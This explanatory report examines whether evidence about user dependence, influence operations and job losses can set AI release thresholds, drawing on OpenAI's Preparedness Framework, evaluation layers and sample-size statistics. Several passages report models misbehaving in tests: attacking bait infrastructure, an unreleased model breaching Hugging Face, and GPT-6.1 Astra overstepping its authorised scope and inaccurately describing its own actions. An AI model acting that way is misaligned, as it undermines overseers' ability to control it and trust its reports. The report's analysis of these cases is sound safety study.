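# Can evidence about user effects and societal impact decide whether an AI model is released?

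## What is a release threshold, and what evidence could feed it?

Companies that build large AI models test them before release, and some have promised in writing to hold back or restrict a model if the tests show it is too dangerous. These promises mostly concern dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer network. A model can also do harm without any unusual ability, by changing the beliefs or habits of the people who talk to it, or by disrupting a labour market or a news system once millions of people use it. It is much less settled whether evidence of such harm can decide a release as firmly as a security test does.

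On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its new model, Astra, was the first of its models to reach the level of cyber ability it calls Critical. The company had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and it planned to open the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers at first.

The other case is the suspicion that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, makes some users dependent on it. Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* described two studies, neither yet peer reviewed. In general, people who spent more time with the chatbot felt lonelier. Participants who already trusted it and who easily became attached to other people also felt more dependent on it. But the MIT researchers followed their participants for only four weeks and had no control group, and OpenAI's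 analysis of over 40 million interactions found that emotional conversations were common only among a small group of heavy users. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reported that some users grieve when an update changes their AI companion's personality. However, Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, described a review of 12 studies that did not establish true attachment or behavioural addiction.

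"Suspected" is therefore the right word for dependence. Even with stronger findings, OpenAI would have needed a rule stating how much dependence was too much and what would happen at that point.

### The parts of a threshold

A release threshold is a level of a stated measure, fixed in advance, at which a developer stops a release or attaches conditions to it. It specifies the measure, the cut-off, the action that follows, and a named decision-maker who must act at a known time.

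For Astra, the measure was skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The cut-off came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the document in which the company lists the severe risks it tracks and its criteria for choosing them. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find flaws that nobody knew of and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity and in many well-defended critical systems, with no human help.
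- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when a person gives it only a broad goal.

The action was to require stronger safeguards, during development as well as before release. The decider was OpenAI itself.

OpenAI reached its decision in steps. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company could no longer rule out Critical ability based on test results and expert assessments. Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent serious flaws. During that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led sessions, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and it gained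 full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

No score on ExploitBench equals "Critical", so people at OpenAI had to judge whether the results, taken together, fitted the written description. Requiring an exact figure from evidence about users would therefore hold it to a stricter standard than the cyber threshold meets. That threshold has force because OpenAI wrote it down before it had Astra's results. Crossing it did not rule out release, because OpenAI concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough.

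Filling in the same four parts for dependence is harder. A questionnaire score could serve as a proxy measure, which researchers can record now in place of the later illness or isolation that worries them. The cut-off might be a certain share of users above a certain score, but it is not obvious who should choose either number. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that any judgement of "safe enough" is a value judgement and needs a legitimate source, such as an expert group, a democratic institution or a deliberation that includes the people affected. They add that the right level may differ between uses, because factual errors matter more in a news application than in a tool for creative writing. This makes it hard to set a threshold for a general-purpose model, which is released once for thousands of uses.

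### What the cut-off can apply to

*Safe for Whom?* (2025), like similar work, distinguishes capabilities, which are what models can do, from propensities, which are how they tend to behave. OpenAI tested both in Astra. The browser attack demonstrated a capability. To test propensity, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard security tasks and, as bait, surrounding infrastructure that they could attack instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attacked the infrastructure in 56% of these tests when it ran without its production safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra never did.

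A developer could also set the cut-off on estimated risk, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) found that companies did not seem to make their large decisions this way, and that those that had defined a level too risky for release had done so by capability. Finally, a developer could use observed harm, a count of injuries or losses that have already happened.

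The table shows how each kind might look for the two opening cases. The dependence entries are illustrations, as are the cyber entries for estimated risk and observed harm.

| Cut-off applies to | Cyber attack | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can build a working attack on a hardened browser | The model can play a devoted companion on request |
| Propensity | The model attacks bait in some share of tests | The model discourages users from leaving in some share of ordinary chats |
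| Estimated risk | Forecast losses from attacks in the year after release | Forecast number of users who become dependent, weighted by severity |
| Observed harm | Break-ins that investigators trace to the model | Users who meet a clinical standard after months of use |

A capability cut-off is useful for cyber attacks because few models have the capability it describes. It would be nearly useless for dependence, because almost any fluent chatbot can play a devoted companion and would meet it. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) argues more generally that models with comparable capability scores can behave differently and affect their users differently. A threshold for harms to users therefore has to draw on evidence of a model's propensities, forecasts, or evidence from users themselves.

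### Three layers of evaluation

A framework by Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind sorts this evidence by what the evaluator examines. They took the idea from safety engineering, where testing each component alone stopped being enough once software and people began to interact freely.

Capability evaluation, the innermost layer, examines the AI system and its parts in isolation, including its outputs, training data and filters. Human interaction evaluation examines whether the system works for the people who use it, which of them it works well for, and what side effects it has. Its results are interaction-level evidence. Systemic impact evaluation produces systemic evidence about the institutions, economy and natural environment around a widely used system. Researchers don't have to work through the layers in order. For example, they can study the economic effects of a comparable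 older technology before a new model is finished.

The group uses misinformation as its worked example. At the capability layer, evaluators check a model's statements against sources such as Wikipedia, or run a benchmark such as TruthfulQA, which measures how often a model gives false answers it learned by imitating human writing. The error rate is a poor guide to harm, because a believable falsehood about an election may fool many people, while a generated video of a cat scuba diving is also false but will fool hardly anyone.

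The human interaction layer covers whether people believe a falsehood. Experimenters show participants synthetic text or images, then test whether they recognise them as synthetic and whether their beliefs shift. Several of the studies that Weidinger and colleagues cite found that AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than human-made misinformation. Others found that repeated exposure raises belief, and that labelling some items as false can make unlabelled ones look more accurate. A model's error rate doesn't measure these effects, and a fairly accurate model could mislead more people than a less accurate one if they trust it more.

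At the systemic layer, researchers study public knowledge. They can track a population's trust in the news or measure how much false synthetic material circulates. One team compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between places with different levels of access to an AI system. Foresight exercises can anticipate harms of this kind, but nobody can measure them until a system is in use, because they appear only after people have adopted it and time has passed.

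A test can involve people without producing interaction-level evidence. When Google assessed whether its Gemini models posed chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, it asked experts to judge the models' answers to 50 adversarial questions. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that people in such studies act as measuring instruments, and that the studies do not record how the model affects its users' own abilities. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly distinguishes tests of a model's outputs from tests of its effects on behaviour, decisions and connected systems.

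Two methods can link such an effect to its cause. An A/B test gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. A randomised trial assigns people or organisations by chance to use a system or go without it, so a later difference between the groups is evidence that the system caused it. Observing how people use a released product is easier, but it rarely separates the product's effect from other influences on their lives.

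Evaluators had done little of this work when the framework appeared. The DeepMind group collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that it knew of up to 10 October 2023. Of these, 85.6% examined capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023, *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*). Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) searched more widely for *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, covering more than 200 evaluations published up to mid-December 2023, and found the same imbalance. They noted that without evidence from real settings it is hard to create "grounded thresholds" for good performance in the world.

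These percentages describe 2023 and count every evaluation equally. A benchmark is fairly cheap to rerun, while a year-long study of users is expensive, so some imbalance would exist even if developers cared equally about all three layers.

Later surveys counted different things but suggest that the gap persisted. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers* (2025) reviewed 9,439 papers from leading companies and universities and found that only about 4% dealt with the effects of real-world deployment. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued at release, including system cards, which set out a new system's test results and limitations. It found that reporting on social impact was sparse, often superficial, and declining in areas such as bias and environmental impact. The review covered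 only properties that evaluators can often assess without considering a particular application, and it left out the effects on trust, inequality and work that a systemic threshold would address.

Part of the explanation is who can gather the evidence. Weidinger and colleagues assign the main responsibility for testing capabilities to model developers, for evaluating human interaction to application developers, and for evaluating systemic impact to governments and other outside bodies. A company like OpenAI is both a model developer and an application developer. But a labour ministry that could detect damage to employment usually has no part in the decision to launch a model.

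### Diffuse, probabilistic and slow

Effects on users and on society are hard to use in a release decision, partly because they are diffuse. The harm to each person may be too small to notice, and it mixes with other influences on that person's life. Weidinger and colleagues cite the link between social media and teenage eating disorders, which people suspected for years and which was difficult to trace even in hindsight. A release decision needs an even narrower measure, the marginal effect, which is the difference one release makes compared with no release.

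The effects are also probabilistic. One working attack on a hardened browser is enough to prove that a model can produce one. Failure to produce one proves less, which is why OpenAI cautiously wrote "cannot rule out" in August. A single case of a distressed user proves very little, because some people would have been distressed anyway. Evaluators need to measure how often an outcome occurs with the model and compare that with the base rate, which is how often it occurs without the model. dpa-AFX's *Daily Use Of AI May Raise Emotional And Psychological Concerns, Study Finds* (2026) reported on an analysis of nearly 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. About one conversation in 1,300 (roughly 1,150 in the sample) involved a distortion of reality, and about one in 6,000 (roughly 250) led to distorted decision-making. The researchers could not tell how many of these conversations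 ended in real harm.

Finally, the effects can be slow to appear. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* argues that current evaluations cannot fully capture harms that emerge through extended use. Even a four-week study does not cover the following year. Pilot projects give earlier evidence, but Weidinger and colleagues warn that the results may not hold after large-scale adoption, when employers, schools and competitors adjust to the technology. Full assessments after deployment avoid that problem but arrive too late to guide the original decision. Weidinger and colleagues connect this to Collingridge's dilemma, in which early evaluation has more power to shape a technology but less information to work with.

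Late evidence is a bigger problem when the developer can't undo the release. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. It can't withdraw copies of an open-weights model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines, though evidence of harm can still inform the next release.

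## What makes a capability limit usable as a stopping rule?

A stopping rule is a condition that a developer writes down before a stage of work begins, and that ends or reverses the stage once a model meets it. OpenAI writes such rules for only a few of the harms that concern it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the document, they cover three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A risk has to meet five criteria to join the list:

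- Plausible: OpenAI can identify "a causal pathway for a severe harm" that frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, would enable.
- Measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
- Severe: a plausible account of how things go wrong ends in "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or in economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.
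- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and without frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel its severe harms immediately, or the harms are inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The criteria determine which risks get a threshold. For each qualifying risk, OpenAI describes a High capability level, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical level, which also requires them during development. Capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm may become Research Categories, which OpenAI studies further. Nuclear and radiological capability is one such category.

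On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Astra was approaching the Critical cyber level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI no longer thought the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, suited the systems it was building. The new version does not seem to have been published by mid-November, as OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. As far as outsiders can tell, the five criteria of April 2025 still apply.

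### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also tracked persuasion. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes that version's Critical level for persuasion, which described content strong enough to "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief. That level had the same form as the cyber threshold, so OpenAI once thought it could at least state such a limit for persuasion.

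OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025 and gave two reasons. It wrote that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and that the framework covers only severe harms, as defined above, and persuasion risks did not fit its criteria. OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed, but the reference to severe harm suggests it was severity.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed the measures that would address persuasion instead. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, prohibits using the models to manipulate political views. Usage policies restrict political campaigning and lobbying. OpenAI's investigators look for misuse, including influence operations, which are covert attempts by governments or other groups to shift public opinion. The company also backed efforts to label the origin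 of media, including proposed laws in Florida and California.

None of these measures is a release threshold. A usage policy binds customers after launch, and an investigation starts after someone has begun to misuse the product. The Model Spec does shape a model before launch, but a model can fall short of it and still be released. When OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, it acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A separate document, which OpenAI (2026) published in May 2026 to show how its practices fit new laws, does cover harmful manipulation.

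*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports an objection to the change from Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution. She argued that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. A single worldwide count of deaths and dollars does not capture such differences.

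An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously, defended the decision. He argued that persuasion is hard to evaluate before deployment, and that it is less well defined and less clearly harmful than a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots were effective at getting people to question conspiracy theories, so a high persuasion score can also predict a benefit. But the difficulty of testing is the better defence, because OpenAI still tracks skill at finding software flaws, which helps defenders as well as attackers.

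### Three harms against the five criteria

OpenAI published its conclusion about persuasion without going through the criteria one by one. The table applies the criteria as written to three harms: emotional dependence on a chatbot, mass influence operations, and the loss of entry-level jobs. "Wording" marks an obstacle that better data could not remove, and "evidence" marks one that better data might remove.

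| Criterion | Emotional dependence | Influence operations | Entry-level jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Met | Met | Met |
| Measurable | Not met (wording) | Not yet met (evidence) | Not met (wording and evidence) |
| Severe | Open (evidence) | Met only if deaths or large losses follow (wording) | Open (evidence and wording) |
| Net new | Open (evidence) | Open (evidence) | Open (evidence) |
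| Instantaneous or irremediable | Not met, except for deaths (wording) | Depends on the outcome chosen (wording) | Not met (wording) |

Plausibility is easy to establish, because someone only has to describe how the harm could happen. A lonely user may spend hours a day with a chatbot, withdraw from friends, and reach a crisis with nobody nearby to notice. A group may run thousands of fake accounts that spread rumours and set off violence. Employers may give a model the routine work that new graduates used to do, and hire fewer graduates. OpenAI doesn't require proof of past harm for the risks it tracks, and it notes in the framework that new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. By the same reasoning, a developer could act on users' dependence before anyone had proved an injury.

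Dependence is hard to fit under OpenAI's measurement criterion, which covers only capability tests. Nearly every chatbot would pass such a test. A trial with users could distinguish between models, but it isn't a capability test, so even a large and careful trial would fail the criterion as written. If OpenAI accepted any reliable measure, the problem would be weak evidence. The MIT study, which lasted four weeks and had no control group, would fall well short.

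Influence operations come closer to having a usable capability limit, because researchers can test how far a model's arguments shift people's views. But the result tracks the harm only loosely, since an operation also needs accounts, an audience, and platforms that fail to notice it. The link between capability and harm is weaker still for jobs. A developer can test whether a model completes a junior accountant's tasks, but whether firms then hire fewer juniors depends on prices, regulation and the demand for accounting. Hiring data would measure that effect more directly, but they would not be a capability test and would arrive after release.

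Nobody has established the rates that determine how severe dependence is. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot regularly and it causes grave injury to one in 50,000 of them. That would be 2,000 people, enough to count as "thousands", but a study of ordinary size would almost certainly miss a rate that low. OpenAI's definition also leaves unclear whether a serious psychological illness is a grave injury.

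Job losses could reach the financial threshold more easily. If a million jobs paying $40,000 a year disappeared, workers would lose $40 billion a year, or $200 billion over five years. These figures are invented, but anyone using real ones would also find that the definition sets no period for adding up the damage and no rule for weighing workers' losses against the savings of employers and customers.

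The definition counts only deaths, injuries and financial losses, so it can miss the harm done by influence operations. Covert manipulation could swing an election without killing anyone or causing a measurable financial loss. More data would not solve this problem.

Other rule-makers have set much lower thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites two state laws, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, which concern risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. However, SB-53 counts property damage from a single incident, so small losses to millions of people could still fall outside it.

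None of the three harms is new in kind. Before 2021, people had already become dependent on games and social media, governments had run influence campaigns, and employers had cut junior posts. But an outcome also counts as net new if frontier AI makes it possible at a scale or cost that was previously out of reach, or for an actor who couldn't have achieved it before. A small group that could hold a separate, tailored conversation with each of a million voters would probably qualify. A fall in junior hiring across most office occupations at once might too. The obstacle is evidence, because researchers would need a base rate from before frontier AI and grounds for attributing the change to it.

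The fixed date helps the case for tracking such harms because, if OpenAI compared each new model only with models already on sale, most harms would soon stop counting as new. But a harm can meet the criterion even when the next release would barely add to it.

The definition of "net new" refers to a "threat actor", which fits dependence on a chatbot poorly. OpenAI sorts its safeguards by two main sources of harm, malicious users and misaligned models that cause harm on their own. A person who grows dependent on a chatbot isn't malicious, and the chatbot may be behaving as its developer intended.

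The last criterion leaves out any harm that is both slow and reparable, however large. Loss of entry-level jobs, for example, would build up over years, and governments could respond with retraining, income support or hiring subsidies. Because these remedies are feasible, the job losses would count as reparable even if no government paid for them, and evidence of ten times the damage would not change the result.

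An assessor could determine whether dependence and influence operations meet the criterion by choosing which outcome to name. Dependence develops over weeks or months, and a user may recover from it, but a suicide that follows from it is immediate and final. Trust in the news declines slowly and may return, but a manipulated election takes effect at once, and few governments would rerun it. An assessor could also argue that either harm meets the criterion by using theories of accumulating risk, in which small harms add up to one that nobody can reverse.

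There is still a good reason for the criterion. Prevention is the only useful response to immediate or permanent harm, so the developer has to prepare before release. If harm is slow and reparable, the developer can watch for it and change the product, but this reasoning holds only if somebody is watching and has the power to act.

OpenAI does not apply the criterion strictly to every risk it tracks. It tracks self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research, as a "potentially irremediable" risk whose harmful consequences are hard to predict, though the risk is not clearly immediate or beyond remedy. If OpenAI read the criterion as loosely for harms to society, some of them would qualify too, so it excludes them based on its judgement about which risks matter most as well as the criterion's wording.

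### How exact the capability limits are

Under the framework, a capability test score only starts a review, so the limits are less precise than the scores make them look. Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that the framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a result that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability level. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a series of attacks by experts.

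The finding reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including the quality of the tests. OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A low score gives limited reassurance, because OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound that users may later exceed with better tools or techniques.

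The written levels are also open to interpretation. A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives a novice "meaningful" help towards a known threat, and it can reach High in cybersecurity by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". For self-improvement, High means the model has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of the Critical level is that a model brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with this pace lasting several months.

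Both self-improvement levels describe how the model affects the people and organisation that use it. OpenAI is therefore willing to base a threshold on interaction-level evidence when the users are its own staff and the effect is faster research.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the second version better than the first but "underspecified". It said the sections on safeguards mostly omit how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, which makes the document a weak commitment. Astra's release supports this criticism. The 2025 text commits OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached it while the rewrite was apparently still in progress. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's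 release two days after the company designated it Critical. OpenAI had strengthened its protections considerably by then, but the 2025 text did not define the Critical standard, so outsiders could not use it to check whether those protections were strong enough.

Thresholds also differ between companies. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber limits of three developers. Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", whereas OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. A single model could count as High at OpenAI without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy called the risk potentially serious but left the threshold undecided, and the February 2026 version dropped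 the category.

To make such limits comparable, Anterola and colleagues propose translating them into expected harm per year. For each type of attack, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They calculate expected harm with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. For example, suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. Expected harm is then $100 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 2%, expected harm becomes $240 million, of which AI accounts for $140 million. A further factor, which reflects how the developer releases the model, is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and lower for restricted access. It can exceed 1 for open weights, because users can copy the model and remove its safety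 features.

A capability test mainly helps estimate the chance of success. The other quantities must come from other sources, and some are very uncertain. For worldwide cybercrime damage, Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. The group presents its parameter values as illustrations, and it found too little evidence to support any figure for biological risk.

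OpenAI has High and Critical levels for biology despite lacking reliable figures for expected harm, and it would be reckless to wait for better estimates before setting them. Lacking such figures is therefore not enough reason to leave out dependence. Researchers could write a similar formula for dependence, with the number of users in place of attempts and the chance of serious illness in place of the success rate. But unlike a capability test for dependence, a biology test can distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one even when the other quantities are unknown.

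### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has also stopped a release because of how a model behaved. On 28 September 2026, it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, GPT-6 Astra's successor, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it told users about the work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests, it inaccurately described its own actions.

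This is evidence of propensity, which is a matter of degree. A model may overstep its instructions in 1% of tasks or in 10%, so a single instance would rarely decide whether it is fit for release. Jain also described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though it had the benefit of being less lazy than earlier models.

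It is less clear whether OpenAI applied a threshold. Jain mentioned a bar, but neither news report gives a score or a cut-off, so readers can't tell whether the company set the bar before it saw the results. The framework does allow for such evidence. Once a model reaches a High or Critical level, OpenAI has to judge whether its safeguards are sufficient, and it may argue that the model shows "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming, a phrase that also has no number attached.

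The previous model served as a rough baseline. A developer could test effects on users in a similar way, by running the same dependence study on the old and new models and holding back the new one if it did worse. But the choice of test would matter a lot. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the bait in OpenAI's own propensity tests. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the UK government's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.

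Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but that no private company should make such decisions. A company that holds back its best model may lose customers, and its competitors may be less careful, so he wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are released. The conflict of interest could be worse when the concern is users' dependence on a model, because the heavy use that may be a sign of dependence is also good for business.

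OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) still described GPT-6.1 Astra as held back. It also said that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. Staff can repeat their tests for deception and overstepping at each review without outside users, but a study of dependence needs people who use the model long enough to form a habit.

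## How much data does it take to detect a rare or slow harm?

A developer planning a study of dependence must decide how many people to recruit and how long to follow them. A few hundred people and a few weeks may be enough to detect a harm that is common and appears quickly. But the harms most likely to justify stopping a release, such as psychosis or suicide, are rare, and some may take months to develop. The developer can calculate how many participants the study needs before it begins, and for rare harms that number is far larger than in the chatbot trials published so far.

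### When a study finds no cases

Suppose a developer gives a new model to 1,000 people and none of them has a psychotic episode. There may still be a risk, because a harm that affects one user in 5,000 would usually not appear in a group that small. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the risk could be. If a study of n people finds no cases, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, which is one in 333 for a study of 1,000 people.

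The rule follows from multiplying probabilities. If each user has a chance p of harm, each has a chance 1 − p of escaping it, and the chance that all n users escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which a study would find no cases only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To rule out, with 95% confidence, a harm that affects one user in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 users with no cases. If it studied only 100,000 users, it would have a 37% chance of seeing no cases of a harm at that rate.

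If a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, a harm that affects one in 100,000 of them affects 12,000 people. OpenAI's framework counts the death or grave injury of "thousands" as severe, so a rate this low could matter to a release decision.

Drug-safety specialists use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect they fear, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a count of zero also depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed people. For example, an online questionnaire sent after four weeks may miss the one participant who is in hospital.

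### Comparing two models

The rule of three applies only to a count of zero. Some people become psychotic or suicidal without ever using a chatbot, so a study of 300,000 users would almost certainly contain cases. To learn whether a new model causes more cases, the developer has to compare two groups, such as users of the old model and users of the new one.

Suppose that 0.15% of the old model's users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and that the new model would raise the figure to 0.18%. Among 1.2 billion weekly users, the difference is 360,000 people. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculations, gives a formula for the number of people needed in each group:

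n = [a√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and p̄ is their average. The constant a controls false alarms, and setting it to 1.96 means two equally safe models will appear to differ in 5% of studies. Missed harms depend on b, which is set to 0.842 to give the study 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With rates of 0.0015 and 0.0018, the formula gives about 287,000 users in each group.

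The number is so large because the formula divides by the square of a very small difference. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* states the general rule that halving the expected effect quadruples the required sample. The table applies the formula to other rates, with the same values of a and b.

| Weekly rate with the old model | Users per group to detect a rise of one fifth | Users per group to detect a doubling |
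|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 287,000 | 15,700 |
| 0.07% | 616,000 | 33,600 |
| 0.001% (one in 100,000) | 43 million | 2.4 million |

A study with 80% power still misses a real rise one time in five. Researchers often accept that, but a developer deciding on a release might care more about missing a harm than about a false alarm. Raising the power to 95% would take about 476,000 users in each group.

A company with 1.2 billion weekly users could fill two groups of 287,000 soon after launch, since together they are about 0.05% of its users. If it checked the results repeatedly during a rollout, it would need a stricter test, because every check is another chance of a false alarm. Before launch, the company doesn't have that many people using the model, so this method can rarely inform the original decision to release.

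### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

The rate of 0.15% comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It is the estimated share of users active in a given week who had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fell into more than one group. At 1.2 billion weekly users, the first two percentages would mean 1.8 million and 840,000 people.

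These figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Someone who is already suicidal may turn to a chatbot because it is available at night and doesn't judge. OpenAI gave no base rate to compare the percentages with, and a national rate of mental illness would be a poor substitute because national surveys usually ask a sample of the population about the past month or year, while OpenAI counted what its own users typed in a week. Users who hide their distress from ChatGPT don't appear in OpenAI's count.

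A chatbot that helps people in distress might attract more of them. A developer that based its threshold only on the prevalence of distress among users could withdraw a model because vulnerable people found it useful.

OpenAI also reported that its latest update to GPT-5 cut the rate of responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% to 80% across several areas of mental health. This evidence about the model's propensities suggests that the update made ChatGPT behave better towards people in distress, but it doesn't measure how many of them recovered.

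False positives also make rare conditions hard to count. OpenAI compares its detection system to a medical test for a rare disease, which can be highly accurate and still flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users would flag 630 people correctly and 999 wrongly. The measured rate would be 0.16%, more than twice the true rate of 0.07%.

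Such errors also make two models harder to compare. With the same error rates, a study would need about 535,000 users in each group, instead of 287,000, to detect the rise in suicidal planning from 0.15% to 0.18%. A new model could also change how users write, causing the system to make more mistakes with one group than the other. A larger sample would not correct this bias, but it would make the company more confident in the wrong result.

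### What the randomised trials found

Random assignment removes the problem of who chooses to use a chatbot. The best-known trial is by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

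The differences between the groups were small. For emotional dependence, scored from 1 to 5, the engaging voice had a regression coefficient of −0.11 compared with text. Personal topics were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. Heavier use was linked to more loneliness and dependence, but these links are hard to interpret because participants chose how long to talk. Loneliness may have led to heavier use, and heavier use may have led to loneliness.

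Loneliness and time with other people both fell over the four weeks, but every group used a chatbot, so the trial could not show why. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the changes. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app for students, in which loneliness fell over the semester in both the group with the app and the group without it. The fall was steeper with the app, but without the second group, all of it would have looked like the app's effect.

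Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial used the chatbot for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. Their emotional dependence averaged 1.45 at the start, close to the bottom of the scale. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

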